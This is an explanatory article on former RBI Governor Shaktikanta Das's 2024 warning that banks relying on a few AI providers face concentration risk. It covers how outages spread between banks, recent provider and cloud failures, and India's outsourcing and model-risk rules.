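# Shaktikanta Das on the risk of banks relying on a few AI technology providers

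## What Das said about dependence on a few technology providers

On 14 October 2024, Shaktikanta Das, then Governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned that heavy reliance on artificial intelligence could leave the financial sector dependent on a small number of technology companies, and that a failure in their systems might then spread across the sector. The warning takes up two sentences of his keynote address in New Delhi, *Central banking at crossroads* (Das, 2024). Das led the country's central bank from December 2018 to December 2024 and has since become Principal Secretary to India's Prime Minister.

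The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) sets interest rates and supervises the country's banks and non-bank lenders. If a lender fails to correct a problem after months of discussion, the RBI can restrict its business. Das described this step as a last resort in the RBI's *Governor's Statement* (2024) of 6 December. Banks therefore take a governor's warning seriously even without a new rule, because the governor runs the body that inspects them.

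### Third-party, concentration and systemic risk

Third-party risk is the risk a bank takes on when an outside company performs a service it needs. Suppose a bank rents a chatbot from a software company to answer its customers. If a thief steals the chat records from the software company, the customers will still complain to the bank.

Concentration risk arises when one bank, or many banks at once, depend on one or a few providers for something important. A bank that runs its chatbot, fraud checks and loan scoring on one company's model has this risk internally. If thirty banks use that same model to check card payments for fraud, the sector has it too, and none of the banks can detect the shared dependence from its own contracts alone.

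Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the whole financial system stops working properly. Das faced this risk when he took office in December 2018. He told Jeffery and Hinge (2023), in *RBI's Shaktikanta Das on financial sector reform*, that the collapse of one large non-bank finance company had almost frozen India's financial markets.

These risks can occur separately. Thirty banks with thirty unrelated chatbot suppliers have plenty of third-party risk but very little concentration. If the banks all shared one supplier, the concentration would still be unlikely to threaten the system if they could do without the service for a week. Das's warning applies only when banks rely on a few outside suppliers for a service so important that losing it would harm others besides the banks that bought it.

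### The AI paragraph of October 2024

Das divided his address into monetary policy, financial stability and new technologies. He discussed AI in a nine-sentence paragraph near the end, after covering cross-border payments and digital currencies and warning that online rumours can quickly leave a bank short of cash.

Das first said that AI and machine learning had opened new avenues of business and profit for financial institutions. He then said that they also posed a risk to financial stability. This is a serious claim, because earlier in the speech he had called financial stability "the essential reason why central banks exist".

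"Heavy reliance on AI can lead to concentration risks", Das said, especially when a few technology providers dominate the market. The word "especially" leaves open the possibility of concentration risk in other markets too. A bank that depends too heavily on one supplier faces this risk even if there are dozens of others. A market with few suppliers increases the risk because it pushes many banks towards the same ones.

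Das then said that concentration could amplify systemic risks because "failures or disruptions in these systems may cascade across the entire financial sector". The word "amplify" fits because banks already lend to one another and share payment networks, so trouble at one can spread to others even without AI. A common supplier would add to that risk.

Das said that banks rely on AI for important work, that a few companies supply it, and that a failure at one of them could cascade through the financial system. He left implicit that such a failure would hit many banks on the same day, which is harder for the system to absorb than trouble at one bank. He also did not explain how a technical fault at a supplier would cause financial trouble at institutions that had never used it. That step is the hardest to establish, and it depends on which tasks banks have handed over and how quickly they could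 do them another way.

In the rest of the paragraph, Das raised a separate problem, that growing use of AI makes institutions more susceptible to cyberattacks and data breaches. He also said that auditors and managers have difficulty interpreting the opaque algorithms that drive decisions, which could have unpredictable consequences in the markets.

Concentration is a separate risk from hacking and opacity. If every bank in India built its own model, hackers could still break in, and loan officers might still be unable to say why the model had refused an applicant, but no single supplier's failure could stop all the banks at once. If one supplier served every bank with a secure and fully explainable model, a power failure at its data centre would still cut off the service to all of them. Remedies for opacity, such as better documentation of models, would not protect the banks from such an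 outage.

Dependence on a few providers and cyberattacks are related risks, because an attacker who breaks into a shared supplier may reach all of its customers. Das listed cyberattacks as a further vulnerability, introduced with "moreover", but did not draw that connection.

He then told banks and other financial institutions to put adequate measures in place against all these risks. He closed by saying that banks should ride on the advantages of AI and Bigtech and "not allow the latter to ...". Bigtech is his term for the large technology companies, from online shopping, search or social media, that have moved into finance. Read strictly, "the latter" refers only to Bigtech, so the closing line is about whether banks or these companies have the upper hand. It is the closest he comes in the paragraph to a general position on how banks should deal with their suppliers.

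### Earlier speeches and the July 2024 outage

Das had discussed banks' dependence on technology companies for some years, at first without alarm. In *Financial sector in the new decade*, Das (2021) predicted that digital companies would serve customers directly or through banks and become "critical pieces" in every part of Indian banking. He advised commercial banks to work with financial technology firms instead of competing with them.

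Das's tone had changed by June 2022. In *Disruptions & opportunities in the financial sector* (2022), he listed concerns about banks and other lenders using the services of big technology companies. One was the operational resilience of critical services, meaning whether they keep running when something breaks. He also observed that some lenders were using outside firms' platforms in their own credit risk assessments, and that new assessment methods, used on a large scale, could create systemic problems such as inadequate checks on borrowers. Unlike an outage, this problem can arise while the software is working, because lenders that use the same software may all make the same kind of bad loan.

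In the same speech, Das said that carelessness in tasks as basic as deleting a system file or installing a software patch often leads to financial and operational losses.

Three months later, in *Fintech as a force multiplier*, Das (2022) used the phrase "concentration risk" itself. He said that a few Bigtechs were gathering and exploiting enormous amounts of consumer data, and that this raised concerns about concentration and "potential spillovers" as their ties with the financial system grew. The scarce resource here is data, and the companies' strength comes from their huge customer base. According to an article in the Reserve Bank of India's *Bulletin*, Bigtechs that many firms use as outside service providers tend to become the platform for many other services, which lets them build up databases and dominate markets. In the September speech Das also asked lenders to oversee their outsourced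 activities more closely, but he was discussing abuses in digital lending, such as extortionate interest rates and harsh debt collection.

In July 2024, a faulty update to widely used security software, not AI, caused a global IT outage. Das discussed it in the Reserve Bank of India's *Governor's Statement* (2024) of 8 August, a speech mostly about interest rates and inflation. The outage was the last of four issues he raised under financial stability, after banks' trouble attracting deposits, the growth of personal loans and lax practice in top-up home loans.

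He said the outage showed that a minor technical change "can wreak havoc on a global scale" and that there was a "fast-growing dependence on big-techs and third-party technology solution providers". He asked banks to build risk management into their IT, cyber security and outsourcing arrangements. He also recalled that the RBI had often stressed business continuity plans, which set out how a bank will keep essential services going when a system fails.

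Das applied the same argument to AI in October. The outage supports only part of what he said then. It showed that one supplier's mistake can reach businesses in many countries at once, but it is not evidence of how AI models fail or how much banks had come to depend on the companies that sell them.

On 26 August 2024, Das opened a conference in Bengaluru with a speech that covered AI at much greater length than the October one but, surprisingly, did not mention that many institutions might be buying from the same few companies. In that speech, *Digital public infrastructure and emerging technologies*, Das (2024) discussed data privacy, bias, misinformation and the need for banks to be able to explain what their models produce. He urged care in using AI for decisions such as approving loans, and told institutions to understand the models they use, answer for the results and set out clearly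 who is liable.

Seven weeks later, in October, Das warned about banks relying on a few AI providers. The warning seems to combine his two August speeches, taking the worry about suppliers from the first and the list of AI's dangers from the second. This is an inference from the dates and wording, since Das did not mention the outage in October or say what had prompted the new point.

### What the warning leaves open

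Das named no company and gave no figures on how many banks use AI, for what purposes, or from which suppliers. He did cite figures on other subjects in the same address, including global public debt (93.2 per cent of GDP in 2023) and the number of Indian startups (over 140,000). He described the risk as a possibility, using "can", "could" and "may", and did not say how likely it was or when it might happen.

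Near the start of the speech, Das said that his observations would be "mainly in the context of central banking across countries", so it would be a mistake to cite it as an RBI finding that Indian banks already depend too heavily on a few AI suppliers. In the section on financial stability, he listed the emerging risks he wanted to discuss, including diverging monetary policies, private credit and falling commercial property prices. He did not include AI in that list but raised it later, under new technologies.

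He proposed no new rule either. On AI he asked only for "adequate risk mitigation measures", without saying what would count as adequate. He had been more specific about online rumours one paragraph earlier, when he told banks to watch social media and strengthen their liquidity buffers, the cash and easily sold assets they hold against sudden withdrawals.

Das had also left the matter to banks in August, and an article under his name in Asia Insurance Post's *Shaktikanta Das, Governor, Reserve Bank of India* likewise treats growing dependence on third parties as a reason for banks to become more resilient. This makes sense for third-party risk, because a bank can inspect its supplier, negotiate a better contract and keep a fallback ready. But a bank cannot control how many of its competitors use the same supplier, and it usually cannot find out. Someone with a view of the whole sector would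 have to count them. The RBI is the obvious candidate, but Das did not say in October whether it would.

### The committee of December 2024 and later remarks

On 6 December 2024, in the last days of his term, Das announced that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) would set up a committee on the responsible and ethical use of AI in finance. The RBI's *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2024) lists the risks as "algorithmic bias, explainability of decisions, data privacy, etc." Das's own RBI statement that day has nearly the same list. Neither text mentions concentration, which Das had raised earlier, or dependence on suppliers, though both include cloud computing, in which banks rent computing power from outside companies, among the technologies changing finance.

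When the RBI explained why it wanted a committee, less than eight weeks after the New Delhi speech, it did not name dependence on a few providers among the dangers. The announcement was short and its list of dangers ended with "etc.", so the omission may not mean much.

The committee's instructions were broad enough to cover dependence on a few technology providers. The RBI appointed its eight members on 26 December, after Das had left office, in a press release titled *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024). Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the committee, and the members included an executive from HDFC Bank and the head of security AI research at Microsoft's Indian research arm. The RBI asked them to identify "potential risks associated with AI, if any", and to recommend how financial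 institutions should evaluate, reduce and monitor those risks.

Das has spoken about AI since then, but no later remark by him on banks' AI suppliers has been found. Business Today's *Shaktikanta Das* (2026) reports that he promoted the IndiaAI Mission at a banking summit that March. The mission is a government programme of ₹10,300 crore (103 billion rupees) to build "sovereign AI capacity" through Indian language models. Such models might make India less dependent on foreign companies, but they would not by themselves remove the risk Das described in 2024, because banks that all relied on one Indian model would be as concentrated as if they relied on one American model.

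## How one provider's failure could spread through the banking system

Das did not explain how a provider's failure would spread through the financial system. The steps below are a reconstruction based on the tasks banks give to AI and on outages since 2024, and he might have described them differently.

Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the RBI, went a little further in a September 2026 speech, *Emerging Technologies in Finance* (Jain, 2026). According to Business Standard's *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks* (2026), he said that a shared dependency could pass disruption or error to many institutions at once. A disruption stops the service, while an error leaves it running but giving wrong answers. Either problem can harm a bank that never bought the service only through payments between banks or depositors' loss of confidence.

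### The layers beneath a bank's AI service

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen card payments for fraud. Its staff work with an application that scores each payment. The application sends the payment details to a model trained by an AI provider. The model runs in a data centre, often owned by a cloud company, on specialised chips that only a few companies design and make. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* adds two more layers, the network and the APIs (the connections through which one program calls another).

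An application company's failure disrupts only its own customers. If an AI model fails, every application built on it stops working, whichever company sold it. A cloud failure can take down many models and applications at once. A chip shortage limits how fast anyone can add computing capacity, which matters when banks need a replacement quickly, but it does not shut down models that are already running.

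A bank that counts only the companies it pays can overlook others it depends on. It may buy fraud checks from one firm and a chatbot from another without knowing that both use the same AI model. Some companies also supply several layers of the technology. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models.

### Lost service, shared errors and late payments

Trouble spreads most simply when many banks lose the same service at once. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* describes fraud detection stalling, money-laundering checks missing suspicious activity and loan approvals freezing. Staff cannot easily take over, because banks have cut back the older manual processes. A bank without its fraud screen must either let payments through unchecked and accept the losses, or hold them and leave its customers unable to pay.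 If twenty banks hold payments on the same afternoon, the disruption will reach shops and employers that have no direct dealings with the AI provider.

Jain said that a tool for summarising internal documents does not need the same treatment as a system that approves credit on its own.

A faulty update or a wrong output can do damage while every system appears to be working. If a provider changes its model, all the banks using it may have the fault within a day. A fraud model might start rejecting genuine payments, which customers would report within hours. A lending model that underestimates risk, a problem close to the one Das raised in 2022, could go unnoticed until borrowers fall behind months later. The banks would still hold the bad loans after the old version was restored. American Banker notes that compliance teams may suspend a working system if they no longer trust its results,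 so an error can also lead to an outage.

The problem can then spread through payments to banks that do not use the provider. If Bank A cannot pay Bank B on time, Bank B may have to borrow or delay its own payment to Bank C. A mild version occurred in the United States on 16 November 2026. Veiga (2026) reported in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* that a software bug inside JPMorgan Chase slowed transactions with Chase for customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks, although those banks' own services were working. Chase expected to fix the bug by the end of the day. No outside supplier was to blame, but a supplier's failure would spread between banks in the same way.

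Lost confidence is harder to predict. Customers who cannot open a banking app may fear for their money, and customers of other banks may be unable to tell a technical fault from insolvency. If enough of them withdraw deposits, a sound bank can run short of cash. This last step is the most speculative, and none of the outages described below is an example of it.

### Twenty banks and five providers

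Sharing an AI provider can make many banks lose service at once. In a hypothetical case, twenty banks use one provider, which has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and all twenty lose the service when it fails. The expected number of bank outages is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2 a day, the same as if each bank had its own equally reliable provider. But with a shared provider, the outages come twenty at a time, about once every hundred days.

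If the banks are instead split evenly among five providers, each with the same 1% chance of failing independently of the others, expected outages are still 0.2 a day, because each bank still faces a 1% chance. All twenty banks stop together only if all five providers fail on the same day. The chance of that is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, which is about once in 27 million years. The chance that at least one bank stops is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, up from 1% with one provider.

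Spreading the banks across providers replaces rare outages that stop the whole group with more frequent outages that stop four banks. The average number of bank outages stays the same. Each bank still loses its service one day in a hundred, so banks have little reason to spread out on their own.

The tiny chance that all twenty banks stop together also depends on the five providers failing independently. If all five run on one cloud that has a 0.5% chance of failing on a given day, on top of each provider's own 1% chance, the chance that every bank stops together rises to about 0.5%, fifty million times higher than before. The expected number of bank outages rises to about 0.3 a day, because each bank can now lose its service through either its provider or the cloud.

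| Arrangement | Expected bank outages a day | Chance that all twenty stop | Chance that some bank stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 1% chance of failing | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Five independent providers, 1% each | 0.2 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Five providers, 1% each, on a cloud with a 0.5% chance of failing | 0.3 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| One more reliable provider, 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

AI providers sometimes fail together. On 3 September 2026, outages at Claude, Grok and ChatGPT overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. A bank using ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have found both disrupted. It is unclear whether the outages had a common cause. Info-Tech's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the cause of Claude's outage and that xAI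 published no root cause for Grok's.

Providers that don't share a cloud could also fail together if customers switching from one service overloaded the next. Mathrubhumi, covering a wave of complaints about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had brought down ChatGPT. Providers could also fail at the same time by coincidence. Claude had another broad outage on 29 September, so it probably has outages on more than the 1% of days assumed in the example.

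### When a more reliable provider is worth the concentration

The main objection is that a large provider may fail less often than small ones, or than a bank's own systems, because it can afford spare data centres and engineers on call all night. Suppose the single provider has a 0.2% chance of failing on a given day. Expected bank outages then fall to 0.04 a day, a fifth of the figure for the five independent providers, but every failure still hits all twenty banks.

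Which arrangement does less harm depends on how much worse it is for twenty banks to have an outage at once than on separate days. The reliable provider causes only a fifth as many outages, so it does less harm until a joint outage is five times as harmful as twenty separate ones. Beyond that point, the five ordinary providers do less harm.

If a customer chatbot fails at several banks at once, the harm is probably not much worse than if it fails at each bank separately, since people can wait or telephone. A shared failure in payment screening could be many times worse, because customers whose cards fail cannot switch to another bank's card, and banks waiting for one another's money all run late. How many times worse is a guess for any real service, but reliability should usually matter more than avoiding concentration for work that can wait a day, and concentration should carry more weight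 where other people's payments depend on the result.

Dividing banks among five ordinary providers would be worse than relying on the one reliable provider if all five used the same fragile cloud. There would be more outages, and the chance of all the banks losing service at once would also be higher, at 0.5% against 0.2%. The 0.2% must include failures of whatever cloud the reliable provider uses.

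Evidence on reliability is mixed. According to Retail Banker International, overloaded older systems at British banks, including Barclays and HSBC, disrupted payments for hundreds of thousands of customers in early 2025. The JPMorgan bug also shows that in-house systems fail. For AI providers, ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives figures from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. Reports about Claude rose from near zero in early 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, as its use grew quickly. Median daily reports about ChatGPT fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later. Complaints are a poor measure of downtime because they rise with the number of users. Still, ChatGPT's improvement somewhat supports the objection, and Claude's record suggests that rapid growth can strain a provider.

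### The outages of 2024 to 2026

The outage Das cited in August 2024 began on 19 July with a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. The Week's *Indian financial system remains largely unaffected from Microsoft outage* (2024) reported that it hit Windows desktops and laptops. That day, the Reserve Bank of India (2024) found minor disruptions at only 10 banks and non-bank lenders, explaining that few banks used the CrowdStrike tool and most kept their critical systems out of the cloud. India's experience is therefore mainly evidence that low dependence protects banks. They would lose some of that protection if they moved important work to AI models in the cloud.

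Twelve days later, trouble at one supplier cut many Indian banks off from the country's retail payment systems. A suspected ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, hit some of the systems that C-Edge Technologies ran for cooperative and regional rural banks. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates the retail payment systems, disconnected C-Edge. NPCI said in *Interruption in retail payments* (2024) that it had done so to prevent a larger impact, and that customers of the banks C-Edge served would lose access to the payment systems while C-Edge was disconnected.

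A ransomware attack took nearly 300 banks offline, about a fifth of India's roughly 1,500 cooperative and regional rural banks, and they were back the next day, according to Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says*. These banks handled about 0.5% of the country's payment volumes according to Finance Magnates' *India's Cybersecurity Crisis*, and 0.5% to 1% according to KPMG (2024). KPMG traced the attack's likely origin to a badly configured server and named Brontoo Technology Solutions, a company that worked with the banks' technology provider, C-Edge, as the firm mainly affected. A bank could have inspected C-Edge carefully and still missed a weakness at Brontoo.

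The NPCI contained the attack by disconnecting C-Edge, which left C-Edge's customers without retail payments for a day. The NPCI could accept that disruption because the banks were small. If the infected supplier had served India's largest banks, disconnecting it would have stopped much of the payment system.

Neither of these failures involved an AI model, and nor did the best-known cloud failure of 2025, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. On 20 October a fault in one of its American regions disrupted a widely used database service (Salmon, 2025, *AWS outage sparks global disruption across banking & services*). The outage affected more than 1,000 companies worldwide, according to Gerace (2025), in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage*. Among them were the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The Independent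 cited 6,925 Downdetector reports about Lloyds at 9.31 that morning. According to IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*, all three banks belong to one banking group and restored their services after several hours.

In March 2026, an AWS failure disrupted services at competing banks. Drone strikes damaged three of the company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a prolonged recovery. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact centre and sent customers with urgent transactions to its branches. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reported disruptions at Emirates NBD as well.

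Failures at AI providers themselves have done much less visible damage to finance. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records an April incident in which one financial technology firm lost access to its AI tools until Anthropic restored its accounts. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) shows that errors in the Claude outage of 29 September started at 14:00 UTC and that most services recovered within an hour. It mentions no banks, and there is no known report of a model provider's outage stopping one. This may be because banks do not yet depend on these models for payments, or because they do not say which supplier failed.

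AI played an indirect part in the American banking outages of November 2026, when Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had trouble in the same week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches for security flaws that AI had found (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Three unnamed people gave a similar account (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Warner's own statement was more cautious and established no common cause (IANS, 2026, *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*), while JPMorgan spoke only of a bug. The best evidence came a week later, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed AI-related security patching for recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

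If that account is right, AI found flaws in a great deal of software at once, and many organisations rushed to repair their systems in the same weeks. No AI provider failed, and the problem did not depend on banks sharing one, so buying AI from different companies would not have prevented it.

### Replacing an AI provider in late 2026

The harm from a failure also depends on how quickly and cheaply a bank can replace the provider or do the work itself. In late 2026 the strongest models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Banks have few alternatives for work that needs the best models, but many more for routine work such as sorting customers' emails.

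A bank can sometimes reach the same model through another company's cloud. During a Claude outage in June 2026, Anthropic told TechRound that customers who used the model through Google's or Amazon's cloud were not affected. Having this second route protects a bank if the provider's own servers fail, but not if the model itself is giving wrong answers.

Open-weight models offer a different fallback. A bank can download the trained parameters and run the model on its own or rented machines, so the maker cannot suspend its account or change the model overnight. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models but good enough for many banking tasks. However, the bank needs chips and skilled staff to run one, and if it rents the machines from its usual cloud company, a cloud failure will stop both the main model and the fallback. Banks that download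 the same model will also share its mistakes.

Switching providers takes preparation even when a good alternative exists. Suppose a bank blocks any payment that its fraud model scores above 0.9. A score of 0.9 from another model may mean a very different chance of fraud, so the bank has to run past payments through the new model and set the limit again. Two language models can also give different answers to the same instructions. For lending, the bank must also check that the new model doesn't treat some groups of applicants unfairly. It can do this work in advance, but it must repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

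New contracts also take time because the bank and the supplier have to agree on price, data protection and liability, and the RBI's exit and continuity requirements affect those terms. The new supplier also needs enough computing capacity. In the twenty-bank example, if one of the five providers fails and its four banks move to the others, each remaining provider must take on a quarter more work. If all twenty banks used one provider and it failed, the replacements would need capacity for the entire load on the same day. A bank that wants guaranteed capacity must reserve it in advance and pay for it while it is unused.

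## What India's rules require of banks that depend on outside AI

The RBI already had rules on banks' dependence on IT suppliers when Das gave his October 2024 speech. In February 2022, while he was governor, it promised guidelines on IT outsourcing and on "managing related concentration risk", according to its *Draft Master Direction on Outsourcing of IT Services* (2022), which followed that June. It issued the final *Master Direction on Outsourcing of Information Technology Services* (2023) on 10 April 2023, and the rules took effect that October.

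When Das told banks to put adequate measures in place, the larger ones had been under binding rules for a year, although they still had time to bring many older contracts into compliance. The existing rules may be why he proposed no new ones.

### The duties in the 2023 Directions

Directions are binding orders that the RBI issues under India's banking law. These directions apply only to material outsourcing, which means outsourcing that could significantly affect a bank's operations if it were disrupted, or harm the bank's customers if it were breached.

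Under paragraph 8, a bank must list the IT services it outsources, include the key companies in each supplier's supply chain, and map its dependence on them. A bank that does this thoroughly should find any suppliers that rely on the same AI model.

Before signing or renewing a contract, the bank must consider the risk of outsourcing to one provider or a few (paragraph 13). It must also "effectively assess" concentration from buying several services from one provider or giving critical work to a small number of providers (paragraph 17).

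The bank's contingency plan must consider switching to another provider or bringing the work back in-house, and the cost and time of each (paragraph 18). Its exit plan must cover different ways the contract could end, and the old provider must cooperate with the new one (paragraph 22).

Paragraph 19 lets banks that share a supplier audit it together. The RBI added this provision after the 2022 draft. A joint audit spares the supplier a separate inspection by each bank, and it is one of the few times banks learn who else uses the same supplier. It also makes a popular supplier cheaper to use, which if anything encourages more banks to rely on it.

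A bank can carry out all of these duties and still depend on one company, because these Directions neither limit how much of a bank's IT one supplier may run nor require a second supplier. By contrast, the RBI does limit how much a bank may lend to a single borrower.

They also left out regional rural banks, rural co-operative banks and the smaller urban co-operatives. Those are largely the kinds of bank that lost access to retail payments when the NPCI disconnected C-Edge in July 2024.

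### The position since November 2025

On 28 November 2025 the RBI replaced the 2023 text for commercial banks with the *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Managing Risks in Outsourcing) Directions*. The new directions combine the rules on outsourcing IT with those on outsourcing financial services, such as processing loan applications. The duties on concentration are almost unchanged.

| Duty | 2023 paragraph | 2025 paragraph |
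|---|---|---|
| List outsourced services and map dependence | 8 | 77 |
| Consider concentration when choosing a provider | 13 | 30 and 66 |
| Assess the impact of concentration | 17 | 62 |
| Consider alternative providers | 18 | 41 and 78 |
| Audit a shared provider jointly | 19 | 72 |
| Plan for exit | 22 | 79 to 83 |

Existing IT contracts had to comply when they came up for renewal or by 10 April 2026, whichever was earlier. The 2023 text had set the same final date.

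Paragraph 95 repeals the earlier outsourcing rules only "as applicable to Commercial Banks", which here excludes small finance banks, payments banks, local area banks and regional rural banks. Paragraph 96 preserves liabilities that arose under the old rules, so the RBI can still penalise a commercial bank for breaking them in 2024. The RBI's published text contained no amendments as of August 2026.

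### A rented model that screens payments for fraud

Suppose a bank screens card payments for fraud using a language model rented from an AI provider and run on the provider's servers. The bank sends the model payment details and gets back a score. It is unclear whether the 2025 outsourcing rules apply.

The service is almost certainly material, since losing it would disrupt payments and a leak would expose customers' data. Paragraph 5(1) includes cloud computing among the IT services covered, and the rented model fits well with an example in paragraph 91, an application that the customer uses on the supplier's cloud.

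However, paragraph 5(2) excludes software acquired "on a licence or subscription basis". It also excludes off-the-shelf products, such as antivirus software, for which a bank buys only a licence and does little or no customisation. The bank probably pays for its model by subscription or by use, and it may use the model as sold.

Read literally, the exclusion would exempt much of the cloud software that the same Directions regulate, because companies usually sell such software by subscription. The RBI probably meant only software that a bank installs and runs itself, since its examples are core banking systems, databases and security products, but the text does not state that limit.

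The RBI appointed a committee on AI in December 2024. Its *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) says that when a bank uses third parties' AI models within its own operations, "this is not outsourcing", and the bank's internal governance applies. If the bank hires a company to perform a service and that company uses AI to do it, the committee would count that as outsourcing. The committee could only advise, and it wrote that this distinction "should be clarified". Three months later the RBI issued the 2025 Directions, which do not include the clarification or mention AI.

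The answer therefore depends on where the model runs, how much the provider adapts it for the bank, and whether the bank is buying a tool or having the provider do the work.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment under the 2025 Directions |
|---|---|
| The bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Probably outside the rules |
| The bank runs an open-weight model on rented cloud machines | The rules cover the cloud rental, but probably not the model |
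| The bank sends payments to a standard model on the AI provider's servers | Unclear |
| The AI provider also adapts the model to the bank's data and maintains it | A stronger case for coverage |
| A screening company does the checks using an AI provider's model | The rules probably cover the screening company, but perhaps not the AI provider |

In the last arrangement, the AI provider counts as a subcontractor only if its service is "specific to" the bank's outsourcing arrangement. A company that sells the same model to thousands of customers could argue that its service doesn't meet this condition. Even the screening company might fall outside the rules if the RBI regarded its work as data validation, because paragraph 53(3) excludes financial technology firms that provide that service.

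If the rules don't cover the rented model, they don't require the bank to assess its dependence on the AI provider, plan an exit or secure a right for the RBI to inspect. A cautious bank would assume the rules apply.

The classification could matter even more in lending. Paragraph 15 forbids a bank to outsource the decision to approve a loan. A bank that lets a rented model approve loans may be breaking that rule if the RBI treats the arrangement as outsourcing, but not if it treats the model as the bank's own software.

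### What the FREE-AI committee found

The committee's report, which the RBI published on 13 August 2025, drew on two RBI surveys from the first half of that year. In the larger one, the supervision department questioned 612 institutions that held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. In the other, the fintech department questioned 76 institutions in more depth and then interviewed technology chiefs at 55 of them.

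The 20.8% figure counts each bank equally, from the smallest co-operative to the State Bank of India. None of the urban co-operatives in the smallest tier reported using AI, and adoption was higher among larger banks, so AI users probably held much more than a fifth of the sector's assets.

Institutions mainly used rule-based systems and moderately complex machine learning. Of the 583 applications in use or under development, 15.6% were for customer support, 13.7% for credit underwriting and 10.6% for cybersecurity. In the smaller survey, 67% of institutions were exploring generative AI, mostly through experiments such as internal chatbots.

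An AI provider's failure would probably have done little damage to Indian banking in early 2025. That is weak evidence about late 2026, because AI models are much better now and banks have had more than eighteen months to adopt them. The published results also do not name the suppliers, so it is unclear whether the 127 institutions relied on a few AI providers or many.

Institutions were poorly prepared for model failures. Only about a quarter of respondents had formal processes for handling AI incidents, and just 14% of the 127 respondents that used AI monitored their models' performance in real time.

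The committee discussed concentration, which the RBI had not mentioned when it announced the committee. It warned of "a limited number of dominant vendors" and said that banks often cannot see a vendor's internal controls and can see even less of its subcontractors. It also said that relying on foreign AI providers for core financial models could expose the system to wider weaknesses, and that institutions using similar models might react to a shock in the same way.

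Three of its 26 recommendations concern this problem. One, Recommendation 4, was to develop Indian AI models for finance and offer them as a public good, partly to avoid dependence on foreign infrastructure. Another, Recommendation 21, was for banks to prepare fallbacks and practise using them, including for when a model keeps running but becomes unreliable.

Recommendation 23 comes closest to addressing the risk Das warned about. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems, including the AI and cloud companies behind them, and update it every six months. Regulators would build a sector-wide repository to track concentration, with institutions' details anonymised. Anonymising the banks would do little harm, provided the regulator could still see which providers they used and for what work.

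### The 2026 guidance on model risk

In August 2024, two months before Das's speech, the RBI published draft principles for models used in lending. On 24 June 2026 it released a draft covering models of every kind, with comments open until 24 July (RBI, 2026).

The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan rates. The draft covers models that a bank buys as well as those it builds, so it covers the rented fraud model whether or not renting it counts as outsourcing. It also applies to regional rural banks and rural co-operative banks, which the 2023 outsourcing rules omitted.

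Under paragraph 46, a bank should validate an outside model itself, even if the vendor supplies a certificate. With a closed model, this mostly means testing the results. The bank could run last year's payments through the model and count how many known frauds it catches and how many honest customers it would have blocked. The bank could not check the training data unless the vendor disclosed it.

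Under paragraph 48, banks should secure contracts that provide enough technical documentation for this validation, audit rights for the bank and its supervisor, and arrangements for continuity and exit. A large bank might obtain these terms from a leading AI provider, but a small co-operative bank has very little bargaining power and may have to accept the provider's standard terms.

Under paragraph 51, a bank whose vendor discloses too little should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting its use of the vendor's model. The bank might let the model sort suspicious payments for staff to review, but not block payments on its own. This would also reduce the harm from an outage, as long as the bank kept enough staff to review payments without the model.

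In paragraph 53, the RBI asks banks using important outside AI models to consider the risks of "dependence on a limited number of model providers". The paragraph also lists supply chain risk, the difficulty of validating models independently, and changes in a model's behaviour when the provider updates it. This is the closest the RBI has come to turning Das's warning into an instruction, but because it only asks banks to consider the risks, a bank could record them, change nothing and reasonably say that it had followed the paragraph.

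The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, wrote in its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) that banks "must" assess supply chain concentration risk, but the RBI's own wording was the weaker "should consider". Under the draft, binding Directions prevail wherever they conflict with the guidance.

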